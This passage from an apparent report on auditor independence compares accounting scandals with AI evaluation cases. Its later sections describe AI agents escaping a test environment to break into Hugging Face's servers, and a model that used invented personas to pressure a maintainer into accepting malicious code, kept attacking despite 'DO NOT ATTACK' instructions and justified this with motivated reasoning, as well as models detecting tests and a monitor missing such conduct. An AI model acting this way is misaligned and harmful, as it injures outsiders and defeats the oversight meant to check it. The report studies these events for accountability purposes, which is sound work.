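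A rival has the skill to test a frontier model and a commercial reason to look hard for faults, like a scientist reviewing a competitor's paper. It also brings tests the developer did not write. But each company had built its tests while studying its own models, so it might be best at finding the faults its own models have.

The two companies also had reasons to be gentle with each other. Each knew the other was writing a report about it, and both benefit if the public thinks frontier developers can check one another. They tested models already on sale, so the exercise could not reveal much about how either company trains or uses its models internally. It was also voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

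### People who change sides, and firms that sell AI

Evaluators and developers draw on the same small group of people. Brundage was a senior adviser at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Public funding does not remove this tie, since Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute.

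A former employee may be more critical of a developer than a stranger would be, especially if they left over safety. Accountants' cooling-off rules are aimed mainly at auditors who leave to work for a client. Barnes has written that METR must compete with frontier developers for staff. A nonprofit will struggle to match those companies' salaries, so its staff may always have the prospect of a better-paid job at one of them.

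Accounting firms have a different tie to AI developers, as resellers and customers. In 2024 PwC became the first firm to resell ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 employees. These firms could easily bid for the AI audits that Illinois will require.

Deloitte would probably pass the SEC's test for financial auditors because it is an ordinary customer. PwC, as a reseller, earns more when OpenAI sells more, and SEC rules would very likely prohibit this business relationship if PwC audited OpenAI's accounts. It is much less clear that Illinois's ban on a "financial interest" would cover the same relationship in a safety audit. Both firms may also use the developer's models in their own work, in which case they would share a tool with the developer as well as a commercial tie.

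### What auditors report

In 2022 Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who audit AI and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Only 1% of survey respondents thought existing regulation of AI audits was sufficient. In 2024 Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with New York's hiring law. Auditors described trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

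Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools. They found many tools for measuring a system against a standard, but less help for discovering harms that nobody had yet thought to measure. Auditors at different firms who use the same ready-made tests risk missing the same harms.

These auditors volunteered to take part, and they have an interest in calling for more access and more audits. Most of them studied hiring tools and other ordinary software, not frontier models. But frontier evaluators report similar access problems at far richer companies, so a lack of money doesn't seem to be the cause.

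### What closeness buys

Evaluators who work inside AI developers argue that there is no good substitute for working there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which weakens any check that relies on sending questions from outside. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) made this last point in May, before the developers offered to embed evaluators.

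Apollo gets work from this arrangement, but the first two reasons are convincing on their own. Nobody can find out from a public product whether a company's staff ignored an alarm. The third reason is less certain because inside access had mixed results in the auditing games. An evaluator negotiating with a developer should probably ask first for training data and permission to train a copy of the model, since these looked more promising in the games than tools for reading the model's internal activity.

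Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about both the state of evaluation science and the field's independence. Embedding evaluators inside a company does not fix poor tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

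Internal auditors exposed far more of the frauds in the examiners' survey than external auditors did. This is some evidence that auditors benefit from being close to the organization they audit, though most of the frauds were small thefts. Auditors who work inside an organization every day notice more, but as the space shuttle committee warned, they can also come to share the developers' assumptions.

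Evaluators can have access to a developer's systems without depending on the developer's goodwill. The Digital Services Act gives a platform's auditor a legal right to data and premises, and the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model for experts it chooses. An evaluator with a similar right could work alongside the developer's engineers and learn from them without worrying about being invited back the next year. METR, Apollo and Transluce have no such right, so a developer can reduce their access or decline to renew it if they become troublesome.

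## Case reports: when independence was tested

Famous cases show that a weakness exists and how it causes damage, but not how common it is. Several thousand American listed companies are audited every year, and the audit most people have heard of is Enron's. When an auditor privately persuades a client to correct a mistake before publication, journalists have nothing to report. AI cases are further biased because outsiders usually hear about them only when a developer or evaluator publishes them or somebody leaks them.

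### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron from Enron's formation in 1985. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. For part of the 1990s it also ran Enron's internal audit. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen auditor.

Enron used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses off its balance sheet. It hid some details from its auditor, Andersen, but Andersen knew a great deal. According to the committee that Enron's board set up to investigate the collapse, Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed its risky accounting and Fastow's conflict of interest, noted that fees could reach $100 million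 a year, and decided to keep it.

Andersen gave Enron a clean opinion every year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, but the team in Houston could overrule him. Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained.

That November, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but this came too late to save the firm.

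Several of the rules Congress adopted in response, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, would not have affected Enron's auditors in time. David Duncan had led the audit only since 1997, so a five-year limit would not have removed him before 2002. Causey had left Andersen in 1991, so a one-year cooling-off period would have ended by 1992. Enron's fees were under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the EU's 15% threshold, although Duncan's own career depended heavily on them. Enron also had an audit committee, but when Duncan told it in 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high-risk, the directors did not ask for a second opinion.

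The ban on certain services would have helped more, because it would have ended Andersen's outsourced internal audit work for Enron and much of its consulting. But an auditor may still discuss with a client how to account for a deal, which is hard to separate from helping to design it. Outside inspection might also have helped. Before 2002 the big firms reviewed each other's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review that became public a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

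The most useful rule would probably have been an internal Andersen rule that stopped people who depended on Enron's fees from overruling Bass. An AI evaluation firm could adopt a similar rule without waiting for a law.

### EY and Wirecard

EY had more ordinary ties to the German payments company Wirecard, which paid it for about ten years as its auditor. EY approved Wirecard's accounts up to those for 2018, but lacked reliable evidence of the large sums the company claimed to hold in accounts managed by a trustee in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard, and had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

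In 2016 one of EY's own employees also warned the firm of suspected fraud by senior Wirecard managers, including an attempt to bribe an auditor in India. EY's anti-fraud specialists began an investigation that ended in 2018, but EY continued to give Wirecard clean audit opinions.

In October 2019, after newspaper reports of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to examine the disputed business. Six months later, KPMG reported that it could not confirm that much of the revenue existed. EY then wrote to the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money by then, and both replied that the documents were false. In June 2020, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and the company filed for insolvency.

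Wirecard paid both KPMG and EY, so the client-pays model cannot explain the difference between them. KPMG reported to the supervisory board, had one narrow question to answer, and started from a public accusation. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was publicly funded and did no better than EY. In 2019 it filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists who had questioned Wirecard's accounts.

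In April 2023 the German audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients, and fined five individual auditors. EY kept its existing clients. Investors have tried to recover money from EY, but in February 2025 a Bavarian court ruled that they could not pursue those claims in the collective test case over Wirecard's collapse. The court did not decide whether EY owed them anything.

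Germany responded in 2021 with a law that ended the option of keeping an audit firm beyond ten years and increased auditors' financial liability. Neither change directly addresses the main failure. Auditors were already supposed to get evidence from a source the client does not control. An AI auditor who has only the developer's logs lacks such evidence, as EY did before it wrote to the banks.

### The inspected firm that knew the questions

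From 2015 to 2017, KPMG learned in advance which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee who had helped inspect it. He brought a confidential list of the audits chosen for that year. A second PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, passed him more information while seeking a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm. A third, Jeffrey Wada, who also hoped for a job there, leaked the inspection plans for 2016 and 2017.

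Unlike Enron's auditor, the PCAOB took no fees from the firm it inspected, and KPMG could not dismiss the PCAOB's inspectors. But KPMG could offer them better jobs. KPMG partners used the lists of audits chosen for inspection to go back over those audits and improve the files before inspectors arrived.

A firm that learns which audits will be inspected can distort the results. Suppose 400 of its 1,000 audits are deficient and inspectors choose 50 at random. They would expect to find about 20 deficient audits, or 40%. If the firm repairs those audits first, the inspectors will find none, but about 380 deficient audits will remain among the other 950.

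The scheme ended in early 2017 when a KPMG partner who had been warned about an inspection reported the warning. KPMG dismissed several senior partners and told the PCAOB. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and cheating by staff on internal training exams. Few people in these cases had their honesty made public, and this partner's became known only because the scheme was already a scandal.

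A ban on seeking work with the inspected firm, like the one in California's AB 1405, targets what Holder and Wada did. If Sweet had waited to discuss the job, the ban would not have covered his use of the list after he moved. A twelve-month cooling-off period would have handled that better, because a list of audits for inspection in 2015 is nearly useless in 2016. California's legislators removed a twelve-month wait from their bill.

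### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Seeing test questions in advance would help an AI developer in the same way that seeing the PCAOB's lists of planned inspections would help an audit firm. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original and very hard mathematics problems. Its selling point was that models could not have seen the problems in training. OpenAI had paid for the set, but under its contract Epoch could not disclose this.

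OpenAI announced on 20 December that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with under 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper. The extent of OpenAI's access became widely known only in January 2025, after an anonymous online post reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

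Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had their questions and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was also preparing 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said it had been a mistake not to insist on telling contributors.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. This lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on them, because OpenAI's December test used a different model, more computing power and a different set of problems.

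The hold-out problems were the safeguard that mattered most, since they let Epoch compare a model's score on questions the developer had answers to with its score on ones it did not. Fifty is a small number for the purpose. If a model's true rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about six percentage points:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.06

The score could easily be anywhere between 13% and 37%. The hold-out could expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but it would probably miss a modest advantage.

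Earlier disclosure would have mattered mainly to the mathematicians, who could have refused to take part or asked who would own their work.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so its reviews of the company's risk reports are a test of what a reviewer can do when it depends on the company mainly for access. Its March 2026 review of an earlier report combined unpublished material from Anthropic with outside research and METR's own measurements of the model (METR, 2026). METR had made those measurements for other purposes, so Anthropic had not selected all the evidence in the review.

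In the spring, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It published the original and updated versions of the review together in May, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. Readers of a financial audit rarely see such disagreements, because an accounting firm and its client settle most disputes before publication.

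Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that its models would pursue aims of their own with catastrophic results. METR published its review on 20 October. Its best guess was that "low" was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

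These two opinions are consistent. A model might pose little risk because it can't do much damage, because it wouldn't try to, or because the company would catch it. METR relied mainly on the first reason. It put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards, and it was not confident that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

An argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker with each release, whereas one based on good safeguards could still hold for a more capable model if the safeguards improved with it. A customer who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily apply the reassurance to a model for which it no longer holds.

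METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason for the redactions, but they made the company look safer than it was, and outsiders who had only the public report could not have known this.

It therefore mattered most that METR could read the unredacted material and tell the public what conclusion it supported. The Illinois bill would give auditors access to unredacted material by law, but it does less to secure their ability to tell the public what that material supports.

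METR's criticism is some evidence that an unpaid evaluator can be blunt about a developer it works with closely. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR still endorsed the rating, which is what most people will remember, and outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator with fewer friends at Anthropic would have endorsed it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator also depends on the developer's staff to explain the material it examines. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

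How much METR saw is partly in dispute. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any requests from METR or Redwood, another safety organisation involved.

A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI alleged the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

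OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the policies or describe what each person had done.

The researchers gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies. They said they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a leak to a news outlet. They worried most about the effect on former colleagues, who could no longer tell what they were allowed to discuss with outsiders.

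ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

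Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still disclose more than the contract allows. OpenAI knows what the three shared but has a reason to present it unfavourably, while the researchers have a reason to present it favourably. There isn't enough public evidence to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

The damage to auditing does not depend on the answer. If an engineer sees METR's contact lose his job over how he dealt with METR, she may answer the next evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. METR would have no specific loss to cite. The accountants' five threats all concern pressure on the auditor, whereas any pressure here fell on the auditor's sources. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo, so employees had more information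 than the public did.

American law protects some people in related positions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud. California's AB 1405 covers employees of the audit firm, so it would not have helped anyone at OpenAI.

A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator would probably have mattered most. Anthropic agreed to terms of this kind for METR's investigation of four incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. METR gets wide access for eight weeks, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. An employee who stays within such terms can point to them if a manager later objects. A written agreement would also protect the developer, because a real breach would be easier to prove.

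### An incident inside a safety test

In the remaining case, the evaluator's own test went wrong. In July 2026, Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had been trying for up to three days to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and found no resulting harm.

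UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

AISI was in effect reviewing its own work, and it was fairly self-critical. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. But it added that Mythos 5 had misbehaved in some runs even with correct instructions.

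Outside experts differed on how serious these lapses were. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that monitoring should have been in place. Apollo runs its own tests and would be hurt by heavy new restrictions on evaluators.

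### Two accounts of the same model

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the model's behaviour on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with simulated internet responses. On a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

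After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An auditor who had only interviewed the model about its intentions would have reached the wrong conclusion, even though the model would have given the right answers. This fits the low grade Ghanem and Al-Bander give to an AI system's account of itself.

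Mythos 5 often justified the attack by asserting that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file with instructions for Claude, though many human programmers who use Claude keep such a file. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported continuing the attack, and they concluded that the model was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning.

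Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) matches AISI's account on the basic facts, including the count of 9 of 43 runs and the test conditions. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", although a company protecting its product could have put most of the blame on AISI's open internet connection.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and Anthropic's later models in 1% or fewer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations reached different conclusions about whether the newer models' lower rates came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested.

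AISI would not rule out the less favorable explanation. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of being in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The rate was much higher for Anthropic's newer models.

Anthropic knows how it trained the newer models, but it also sells them. AISI has no product to defend, but it admits that it lacks the training data needed to explain the behaviour with much confidence. AISI's caution seems better justified here, because the public results cannot separate the two causes.

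The agreement between the accounts is also weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate investigations would be. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two teams worked closely, shared transcripts and discussed their findings. In AISI's larger experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran the simulated scenarios and was also one of the eight models tested.

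That choice could have affected the result if Anthropic's models found it easier to recognise a scenario run by a related model. One finding counts against this, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its surroundings were fake in 89% of runs, the most of any model, while Anthropic's models did so in under 10%. But Anthropic's models were good at suspecting an alignment test, which is a different kind of recognition. AISI could check by repeating some of the scenarios with another company's model running them.

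Anthropic relied more heavily on a shared tool when it searched its own records for similar incidents. After a first scan for signs of internet access, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an Anthropic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of those incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. If Claude accepted similar reasoning in other transcripts, it would have reported no new serious incidents even if there were some. Having people review a random sample of the cleared transcripts would show how likely that is.

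Live monitoring and a narrower internet connection would have mattered more in the incident itself than any rule about independence, and AISI has since tightened both. The useful rule for the investigation would be the one aviation has followed for decades, that a body other than the airline or the regulator investigates an accident. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review. METR ran neither the test nor the model, although six of its staff have desks at Anthropic.
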